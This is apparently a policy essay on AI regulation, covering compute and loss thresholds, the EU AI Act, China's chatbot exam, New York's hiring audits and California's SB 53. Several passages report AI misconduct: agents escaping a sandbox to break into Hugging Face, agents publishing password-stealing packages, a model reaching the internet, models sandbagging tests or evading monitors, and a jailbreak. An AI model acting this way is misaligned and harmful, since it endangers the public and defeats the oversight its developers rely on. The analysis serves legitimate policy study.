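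Kumar and Manning found a more stable way to pursue the second purpose. A rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would catch about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. If the largest run took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵. The threshold would change without a vote, but regulators would need to know the size of the largest run, which developers often keep secret. One company's very large run would also raise the threshold for everyone else, even if their models had not become any safer.

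### A first filter that officials can amend

Supporters of compute thresholds never claimed that they measured danger precisely. An earlier paper, also called *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), recommends using them to decide which models need further scrutiny, such as capability tests and risk assessments. The results would then help determine which safety measures are appropriate. On this view, a committee could set the wrong threshold and still choose the right safety measures. The paper also recommends that regulators update the thresholds and combine them with other measures.

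That is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch too many models, provided the first check is cheap. If a basic review cost $200,000, reviewing 150 models would cost $30 million, a small sum compared with the cost of training one frontier model. It is a weaker answer to Kaplan's figures, because later tests can clear a harmless model that the filter caught by mistake but can't catch a dangerous one that the filter missed. A first filter should therefore err towards catching too many models, which favours the European threshold over the American one.

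Erben and colleagues explicitly choose the second purpose. They recommend using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because improving efficiency makes it hard to track a fixed level of ability. They would count all computation that directly contributes to updating the deployed model, unless it met clear criteria for exclusion. Regulators and expert groups would review the threshold regularly. They admit that their recommendations would probably have been different if they had written the study a year earlier.

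The AI Act lets the Commission follow this advice. It says the Commission should amend the threshold when technology requires it, through a procedure much shorter than passing a new law. In California, only the legislature can change the definition of a frontier model, though from January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update it. The vetoed Senate Bill 1047 would have let a state agency set the threshold itself from 2027.

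None of the frontier thresholds seems to have changed in response to evidence by December 2026. The two federal thresholds disappeared with the policies that contained them when a new administration took office. The Commission revised a related figure before it took effect. In April 2025 it proposed treating 10²² operations as a sign that a model was general-purpose, and after consultation its July guidelines raised this to 10²³. So officials can correct such a number within three months while they are still drafting, but it is not yet clear whether they will do so once companies have organised themselves around it.

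This record only partly supports the knowledge argument. Lawmakers could not have known in 2023 which training methods would succeed, but they knew efficiency would improve, which is why the executive order and the AI Act both provided for updates. Figures on actual training compute were missing because developers held them. Requiring developers to report the figure for every major model, including those under the threshold, would have revealed the problem without anyone having to predict it.

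In November 2026 California's Government Operations Agency recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If the legislature also applies these standards to developers below the compute threshold, the choice of threshold will matter less.

### What could replace compute

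Ball and Ramakrishnan would base coverage on the company instead of the model, using something like its spending on AI research. California's revenue test already does this in part. Such a rule would still cover a rich developer that learned to train good models cheaply, and lawyers would have less reason to argue over whether distillation counts. It would miss a small company that made a dangerous model on a small budget, which becomes easier as training becomes more efficient.

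A capability index would come closer to measuring what lawmakers care about. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, using an approach developed by Ho and colleagues. It reflects improvements from both reinforcement learning and pretraining. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the speedup starting around the time reasoning models appeared.

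But a score can be hard to use as a legal limit. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of about 154, with an uncertainty range of 151.5 to 158.4. If the legal limit were 155, nobody could be sure whether the model exceeded it. A developer also learns the score only after training, and a model that recognises a test might do worse on purpose. And because a general index measures general ability, a model that was excellent at virology but mediocre at everything else could score below the limit.

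Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using a different measure in November 2026, pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text before any later training. The model assigns a probability to each token that comes next in the text, and the loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities. If the model always gives the right token a probability of one in eight, the loss is ln 8, or about 2.08. At one in four, it falls to about 1.39. Pachocki suggested that AI companies agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only once they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

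Loss has an advantage over compute because it falls when developers find better pretraining methods, even if they use no more operations. It is also relevant to monitoring, because OpenAI linked perplexity, another way of expressing loss, to unwritten reasoning.

Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but had three objections to using loss as a limit. Loss does not measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training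 with OpenAI's* (2026).

The two companies measured loss on different text, and the scores came from tests run under different conditions, so small differences mean little. But the 12-point gap between GPT-4.5 and o3 is harder to dismiss. Loss can also fall without a matching rise in capability. METR calculated that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than from 2022 to 2025, while measured capability has not sped up nearly as much.

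Kaplan also thinks that companies could cheat easily, because they can change training in ways that make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. This would be a serious defect in a law. A compute threshold may be harder to evade, because a developer that wants to use less compute has to give up something of value or find a better method. A regulator could score every model on the same unpublished text, but a developer could still train its model to predict such text badly.

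The remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, a rule meant to slow the development of dangerous models could make each of them more dangerous. Risk would then move to a less regulated part of training, much as Paz argues it moves to less regulated places.

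Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three others: how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to the dangers lawmakers have in mind but much harder to measure. An auditor with access to a company's computing records can add up operations, but finding out whether a model can evade a monitor takes skilled testers and a lot of judgment. Anthropic's proposal would therefore give independent evaluators access to the companies' internal work.

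## Detailed AI rules in the European Union, China and New York City

A compute threshold determines only which models a law covers. The European Union, China and New York City have also written rules for what companies must do, and all three started before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. European lawmakers expected to know what each AI system was for. Chinese officials expected to judge a model by its answers to test questions, and New York's city council expected employers to admit that they used hiring software.

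### The European Union's list of uses

The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 sorted AI systems by the use their makers intended. It proposed banning a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and classed others as high-risk, including choosing job applicants, marking exams and running power grids. The maker of a high-risk system would have to manage its risks, check its training data, keep records and make sure a person could oversee it. Makers of most other systems would have light duties or none.

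ChatGPT did not fit this scheme, because one model could suggest a diagnosis, write a poem and fix a computer program. Lawmakers were still negotiating the Act, so they added a chapter on general-purpose models, with extra duties for those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. If it had passed in 2022, they would have had to amend a law that companies were already preparing to follow.

Leicht argues in *A Moving Target* that lawmakers first aimed the Act at finished products, just as general-purpose models took over. They then aimed it at large training runs, and developers began getting better results by letting models think for longer. Leicht supports transparency rules but concludes that nobody yet knows enough to write a comprehensive AI law. This account is fair for frontier models but less fair to the rest of the Act. Software that ranks job applicants does the same job whichever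 model it runs on, so lawmakers had no reason to drop the rules for it when ChatGPT arrived.

### Standards that came late

The Act states the duties for high-risk systems in general terms. For example, a system must have an "appropriate level of accuracy", and lawmakers left the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to work out what that means for a given product. A company that follows their standards is presumed to comply. In May 2023 the Commission asked for the standards by April 2025, but the committees missed the deadline.

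The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that by late 2025 companies could not tell how to demonstrate compliance. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which became law on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties would have begun. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected" to the late standards and to member states that were slow to set up their supervisors.

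| Duty | Original start | Start as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bans in the original Act | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, with a limited exception until 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems on the Act's list of uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
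| High-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The listed high-risk uses will therefore come under the law more than six and a half years after the Commission first proposed regulating them. According to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*, the new dates are meant to ensure that the standards exist first, but they don't guarantee it. The Commission had wanted the duties to start after it confirmed that the standards were ready, or on these dates at the latest. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates, so if the committees are late again, companies will face a deadline without finished standards, as they did in 2025.

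European lawmakers had tried to avoid the knowledge problem by setting goals and letting specialists choose the methods, but the specialists could not agree on methods in time. Some of the delay was ordinary committee work, but the specialists also had to decide how to measure things such as a system's robustness, a question researchers had not settled.

Officials also drew on experience with parts of the Act already in force when they amended it. The original law required every company that supplied or used AI to ensure that its staff understood the technology. Companies reported that this strict duty did not suit all of them, and the amended version calls only for measures to help staff learn about AI.

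The new ban on intimate images followed a scandal involving Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The scandal broke around the start of 2026, and the ban applied less than a year later. It covers systems meant for making such images. It also covers any system that can foreseeably and repeatedly be made to produce them, unless the provider has reasonable and adequate safeguards. The preamble lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output. Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably reduce the likelihood of such images. Lawmakers were responding to an easily recognised hazard, and they specified the result they wanted and offered the measures only as examples.

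### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The chapter on general-purpose models is even less specific than the high-risk duties. Developers of the most capable models must test them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act left the details to a code of practice. Thirteen independent experts drafted it between September 2024 and July 2025, with comments from nearly 1,000 participants. They published three drafts before the final Code, which came out about ten weeks late and three weeks before the duties began.

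Its safety and security chapter lists four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. For each risk, the company decides in advance how much it will accept and which test results would show that a model exceeds that level. It tests the model, usually with help from independent evaluators, chooses safeguards and reports all this to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must also report serious incidents to the office, within two days if a model has disrupted critical infrastructure and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

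This is a management-based rule, and its weak point is that a company can set its own limits generously.

About two dozen companies had signed the Code by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties still apply to Meta, which has to show in some other way that it meets them.

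The Commission gained the power to enforce those duties on 2 August 2026, a date the amendments did not change, as ComplexDiscovery reported. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, and that they can expect "increased trust".

The clearest public test of the system so far came when OpenAI told the AI Office that its models had broken into Hugging Face in July 2026. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) doubts that the Act itself required the report. Lawmakers didn't update the Act's definition of a serious incident when they added the chapter on models, so it still covers only events that lead to death or serious injury, disrupt critical infrastructure, infringe fundamental rights, or seriously harm property or the environment. Of these, only harm to property could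 plausibly describe the break-in, and "property" here seems to mean physical objects.

The Code and the Commission's guidelines fill the gap by adding serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither binds a court. The Act may also not cover models that a company uses only internally, such as the one mainly responsible for the break-in. The incident was easier to bring within the law because GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that month, was also involved. OpenAI did not report an earlier incident in May 2026, when its agents flooded a public library of Ruby software with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords. It has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. One report and one known omission are too few to show how companies in general will behave, but they do show that reporting still depends heavily on how a developer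 interprets the duty.

Lawmakers left details for the Code to settle, and experts filled them in with the knowledge available in 2025. The experts could therefore take account of reasoning models that did not exist when lawmakers agreed the Act. Kaplow would call this settling the content late. It worked better here than the attempt to settle the high-risk details through standards, perhaps because the Code lets each company fill in the hardest numbers. The Code is not yet evidence that central rules can adapt, because it did not replace an earlier version that had proved wrong. That evidence would have to come from its revisions. The Commission plans to review the Code at least every two years, which may be too slow for measures that become outdated as quickly as monitoring of written reasoning has.

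### China's exam for chatbots

China regulates AI one type of product at a time. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022, and rules on deepfakes and similar synthetic media that took effect in January 2023. ChatGPT surprised Chinese officials as much as European ones, but China had draft rules for generative AI by April 2023 and final rules in force by August. The final rules took effect less than nine months after ChatGPT's release, compared with 32 months for the European Union's duties on general-purpose models.

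The agency also changed its mind quickly. The April draft required training data and a model's output to be true and accurate, which no developer could have guaranteed. In the final version, three months later, the agency asked for effective measures to improve accuracy and exempted models that a company did not offer to the public in China. It called these rules "interim measures", so companies can expect more changes, which the agency can make without going to the legislature.

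Anyone offering a chatbot to the Chinese public must assess its security and file it with the agency first. In February 2024 the national committee for cybersecurity standards explained how to do the assessment in a document called TC260-003. It lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical advice. It then sets the exam:

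| What the company tests | Minimum size of test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
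| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |

An obvious way for a company to cheat on the refusal test is to make its chatbot refuse anything about politics, so the rule in the last row requires the second bank to include harmless questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups. Officials who had thought only about dangerous answers would probably have left these questions out.

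The company writes its own questions, but the bank must contain at least 50 for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the others. A risk with 20 questions in a bank of 2,000 would supply about ten of the 1,000 in a random test. A model could get all ten wrong and still score 99 per cent, so the overall pass mark gives little protection against risks with few questions. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that the agency's officials were also questioning the models directly.

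In November 2025, a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced the document and kept its main numbers, although models had changed a great deal in the meantime. The standard is formally voluntary, but a company that wants its filing accepted has good reason to follow it. The Cyberspace Administration quickly writes rules for new kinds of products (it published a draft on human-like AI companions in December 2025), but that does not mean anyone has checked whether 90 per cent was the right pass mark.

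The exam mostly tests what a chatbot says. TC260-003 also tells companies to watch for long-term dangers, such as models that deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it sets no test for them. The same committee's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from September 2025, discusses such dangers at more length but is not binding.

If a model just meets a pass mark of 95 per cent for refusing the questions it should, someone who asks 20 independent ones has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. An official worried about public opinion may accept that risk, because one stray answer reaches one user, but an official worried about an epidemic could not.

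By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had completed China's national filing. That is far more active compliance than in New York, but it doesn't show how much harm the rules prevented. The rules do seem to affect what Chinese models say about politics. When DeepSeek's R1 chatbot became popular abroad in January 2025, users quickly found that it would not discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. But Chinese companies had reasons to censor their products long before any test was required, so the standard's numerical requirements may not have added much.

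The evidence on other dangers is less favourable. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested a later version of R1 and found that it complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. As an American agency, the center had an interest in this result. It also tested a downloaded copy without the filters on DeepSeek's own service, and the Chinese exam applies to the service. But anyone can download the model, so a rule that covers only the service misses much of the hazard.

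### New York City's missing audits

New York's Local Law 144 is the simplest of these rulebooks. The city council passed it in late 2021 to regulate software that screens job applicants. An employer that uses such a tool must hire an independent auditor each year to check it for bias by race and sex. The employer must also post a summary of the audit on its website and tell applicants about the tool. The city delayed enforcement twice while it wrote the detailed rules, and began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

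The audit compares how often different groups succeed. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's rate divided by the men's is 0.8, which just satisfies a rule of thumb that American regulators use to spot possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to report this ratio but sets no minimum for it.

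Four months after enforcement began, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each, as a keen applicant might. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that they found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, only 14 had posted an audit.

Nobody can say how many of the others were breaking the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule another conclusion. The law may therefore apply to only one of two employers running identical software, depending on how each describes its own decisions. Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out that the companies make that judgment themselves. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law,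 falls outside it, or put the audit where nobody would look, and Wright and colleagues named their paper after this situation. When Consumer Reports wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company had posted an audit with a long disclaimer saying its tool was not covered.

According to SHRM's *New York City AI Law*, early drafts of the law covered most such tools, but the city narrowed the scope late in the process. Gerchick and colleagues say that industry lobbying helped shape the definition.

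Even an employer that knew the law covered it had reason not to post its audit. The largest fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 over a year if each day counts as one violation. If the employer put its chance of being caught at one in 20, its expected fine for the year would be about $27,000. But posting a bad result could give evidence to federal regulators or to rejected applicants who might sue. Wright and colleagues report that auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) described clients that had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The auditors also thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below 0.8, but only nine of the 386 ratios in posted audits were that low.

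By November 2024 Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 audits, covering about 2 per cent of the 500 largest American companies, although nearly all of those companies use software to handle applications. The audits also left out many applicants whose race or sex was unknown, which can change the result. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a healthy ratio of 0.9 between the women's rate and the men's. If another 100 women did not state their sex and 30 of them advanced, the true ratio would be 0.75.

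The city did little to find this out. Its consumer and worker protection department waited for complaints from applicants, who usually couldn't know that employers had used software to assess them. The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined the department's work up to June 2025 and called its enforcement ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department's staff had found one problem when they reviewed 32 companies' published audits, but the state's auditors found at least 17 when they reviewed the same companies.

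The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, which cover complaints, training and closer inspection of the tools but would not change the definition. It has since become more aggressive. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner, a larger budget and a research division able to handle complex investigations, and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. If the department starts fining employers, the number of audits may rise, and any increase would show how much of the law's failure was due to weak enforcement.

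The council knew which measure it wanted, and auditors could carry it out, so the result was not due to ignorance of what to require. But an audit with no pass mark reduces bias only if someone acts on the findings. The council relied on embarrassed employers and well-informed applicants to do that, but it let employers decide whether an audit would be published at all.

### Speed, fit and effect

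| Rulebook | Speed of revision | Fit to the hazard | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk uses | Eight months to postpone the duties | Good for products with one main use | None yet, because the duties have not begun |
| EU, general-purpose models | About ten months to write the Code; reviews at least every two years | Fairly good, though doubtful for internal models | Reports and plans; too early to measure harm |
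| China, generative AI | Months for a new product; main test numbers unchanged since 2024 | Close for political content, poor for catastrophic misuse | Hundreds of filings and visible censorship; little on other harms |
| New York City, hiring software | Changes to enforcement after about two and a half years | Poor, because employers decide whether they are covered | Few audits; nobody can tell whether discrimination fell |

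China can change its rules quickly because one agency has the power to write them. That agency can soften an impossible requirement in three months, but it can tighten a political one just as quickly, and companies have few ways to challenge it. The European amendments took longer because they needed the agreement of a parliament and 27 governments, but this process opened the reasons for them to public argument.

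How well each rule fit the problem depended more on who decided what it covered than on how detailed it was. The Chinese standard has the most numbers of the three and closely fits the government's main worry. New York's law failed where employers classified their own software, and the AI Act has a similar weakness. A company whose system is on the list of high-risk uses may decide that the system poses no significant risk and so avoid the main duties. It must write down its reasons before selling the system and enter the system in a public database, and the authorities can ask to see the reasoning. New York requires no such record. If every large employer had been required to declare in one line whether it used hiring software, the city would at least have known how many audits to expect.

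None of the three governments arranged to collect data comparable to the injury claims that researchers used to judge California's workplace inspections. New York collected no figures on hiring before July 2023, and China has published no comparison of chatbots before and after the exam. To know in 2030 whether its high-risk duties did any good, the European Union will have to start collecting figures on the listed uses before December 2027.

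### What defenders of the early rules say

Supporters of these laws can point to benefits that a count of compliant companies doesn't measure, such as a supply of people who know how to do the work. Wright and colleagues severely criticize Local Law 144 but credit it with creating a market for auditors and a place to try out methods. Because the audits were published, Gerchick and colleagues could show in detail what was wrong with them. The next legislature to require audits can copy their recommendations, which include a central archive and a standard format. New York learned this with fairly little harm, because one bad audit affects a limited number of people.

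Early rules also give people common terms. Companies that signed the Code now have to report on the same four risks, so their plans are easier to compare. OpenAI has called for worldwide standards on incident reporting, and LawAI suggests that the European scheme could be the starting point once its definitions are clear. But the usefulness of shared terms depends on how well they are defined, and the first definition of "serious incident" did not cover a cyberattack by an AI model.

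Defenders of the AI Act add that politics, as much as ignorance, caused the delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause, and the Trump administration was also pressing for changes. But the committees had already missed their deadline for the standards before the companies wrote. The Act allowed the Commission to write its own technical specifications if the standards were not ready, and companies that followed those would have had the same presumption of compliance. The specifications would have been hard to write, for the same reasons that the committees were slow, but the Commission could have tried writing them for the best-understood duties, such as keeping records, and postponed only the rest.

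## Frontier AI companies under flexible rules and voluntary commitments

California's legislature first tried to name some of the measures AI companies must take, and a year later left the choice to the companies. Senate Bill 1047 would have required a developer, before it began training a large model, to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training run and every copy of the model under the developer's control. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) set out their approach, which became known as "trust but verify". In September 2025 Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, which requires each large developer to publish its own safety framework and follow it.

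Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, present the new law, SB 53, as a way to ease the timing problem that Collingridge described. The law lets companies choose the safety measures because they hold much of the expertise. It also makes them disclose evidence so that officials can check their claims and legislators can write better laws later.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
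|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the measures | Partly the legislature, partly the company | The company |
| Shutdown | The company must be able to stop every copy it controls | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Largest fine | For a first violation that caused serious harm, 10% of the cost of the computing used in training | $1 million per violation |

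SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the maximum fine for a first violation would have been at least $10 million. An early version of SB 53 would have required independent audits starting in 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement to satisfy opponents, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

A framework must cover certain topics, such as how the company tests for dangerous abilities, protects unreleased model weights and manages risks from models it uses only internally. The company decides what to promise on each topic. It must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

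New York and Illinois have followed California with their own frontier AI laws, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the three laws share a common framework. New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office in its financial regulator. The version its legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law omits this ban. John Bailey, who compared the three laws for AEI, considers mandatory transparency the right place to start because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that all three laws let companies meet some duties by complying with equivalent federal standards. A better federal rule could therefore replace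 parts of these laws without new state legislation.

Comparing the states will not show whether published frameworks work better than other rules, because the laws are so alike and apply to the same few companies.

### The first year of enforcement

The first accusation that a company had violated SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in the company's framework. A watchdog group, the Midas Project, said the framework therefore required extra safeguards against a model that deceives people or sabotages safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods,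 and that it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for this ability.

A company that writes its own rule can also claim to know best what the rule means. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. Treating safety frameworks the same way would give companies a reason to write them clearly. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, found the episode especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

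The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 happened while OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack with their safety filters switched off. About 700 AI agents took part, according to Mission Local. California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, because the law covers only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm. It also excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

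California turned to other laws. Its attorney general opened an investigation in August, issued a subpoena in late September and sued OpenAI in mid-November. *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The state also alleges a public nuisance, a legal doctrine that predates computers by centuries (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). A private class action relies on a California law against computer fraud (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Broad duties and liability could cover an event that the drafters of the reporting rule had not foreseen, though no court has yet decided whether OpenAI breached those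 duties.

OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law the company had previously opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November, Newsom proposed giving California emergency power to shut down AI systems, according to Rubio-Licht (2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). He had vetoed a bill with a shutdown requirement two years earlier.

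### How companies changed their frameworks

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that all three leading developers have retreated from their safety promises, or found ways around them, in the past two years. ARI gives no examples there and does not name the companies, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the obvious candidates. Their own documents contain examples for all three, though Google's are the weakest.

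In its first framework, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outpaced its ability to make them safe. In February 2026 it replaced this with a narrower promise that depends partly on what rivals are doing. It gave several reasons: tests often could not determine whether a model was dangerous, governments had not acted, and one company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. Jared Kaplan told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

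In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to let the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the danger. The revision also removed persuasion from the dangers the framework tracks, leaving it to other company policies. Five months later, Google added harmful manipulation to its own list. Two well-informed companies had moved in opposite directions on much the same hazard, so at least one was probably wrong.

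Google has warned in its framework since February 2025 that its adoption of the measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. In 2023 it promised the White House that it would produce reports on significant new models. When it released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model in March 2025, it did not publish a safety report until about three weeks later, though this delay was less serious than abandoning the promise would have been.

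Loosening a framework can be a reasonable response to evidence. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had led to frequent tests at the expense of thorough ones. To judge such a change, an outsider can start by asking whether the company's reason would still hold if it had no rivals.

| Change | Would the reason hold without rivals? | What a sceptic could point to |
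|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024: full tests every six months | Yes | Models can improve a lot in six months |
| OpenAI, April 2025: persuasion dropped | Yes | Google soon added a similar danger |
| OpenAI, April 2025: exception for rivals' releases | No | One careless company could loosen everyone's safeguards |
| Anthropic, May 2025: security standard no longer covers some employees with access to systems that handle the weights | Yes | Anthropic first applied the standard eight days later |
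| Anthropic, February 2026: pause promise narrowed | Partly | The promise went as models became more dangerous |

A change to a limit also deserves suspicion if it comes days before a release, even if the reason is sound. A company has little to gain from changing a limit long before any model approaches it. Outsiders can check whether the company published the test results behind the change, and whether its revisions ever make the framework stricter, as Google's did when it added manipulation.

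SB 53 helps a little by requiring companies to publish their reasons for changing their frameworks, although it does not require those reasons to be good. Because companies have 30 days to publish, a developer could apparently loosen its framework, release a model and explain the change afterwards.

A company that loosens a safeguard because of its rivals may still think the safeguard is worthwhile. Several companies might each be willing to pause if the others did, and yet none of them pause. A law that bound them all would remove that excuse, and legislators would not have to discover a better measure than the companies had already chosen. The knowledge argument is an objection to a different case for regulation.

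### Pauses and delays in 2026

After the July break-in, companies took several costly steps that no law required. Axios reported that OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Since then, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), frontier training has run without live internet access, the strongest models continually test the barriers around them, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

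That last measure resembles the shutdown ability SB 1047 would have required, so legislators in 2024 had identified a precaution that a leading developer later thought worth having. It might not have prevented the July break-in, though. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests. A company can't shut down a model it doesn't know is loose, so a shutdown rule would also have needed a monitoring rule.

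OpenAI also introduced safety cases, and now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and again before release. On a North Sea oil platform, a regulator must accept the operator's safety case before work can begin. No outside body has that power over OpenAI, so its safety cases are more likely to have the problem Haddon-Cave found in the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft, where people who already believed the system was safe wrote the argument to fit that belief.

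Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay. The company also held back the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and said it would wait 14 days before using each new model for capabilities research. Smaller-scale research continued during the delay.

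The AI Futures Project estimated in December that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or between one and two hours for each day of delay. This estimate comes from a forecasting model and does not measure what Anthropic's engineers might fix in those six weeks. But it suggests that one company can do little to slow the field.

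*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes another way Amodei hopes to influence rivals, a "Race to the Top" in which Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, attracts staff because of it, and asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he writes, other companies become much more interested in the practice. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand. The race would give developers a reason to keep looking for better measures without a regulator, which the knowledge argument requires.

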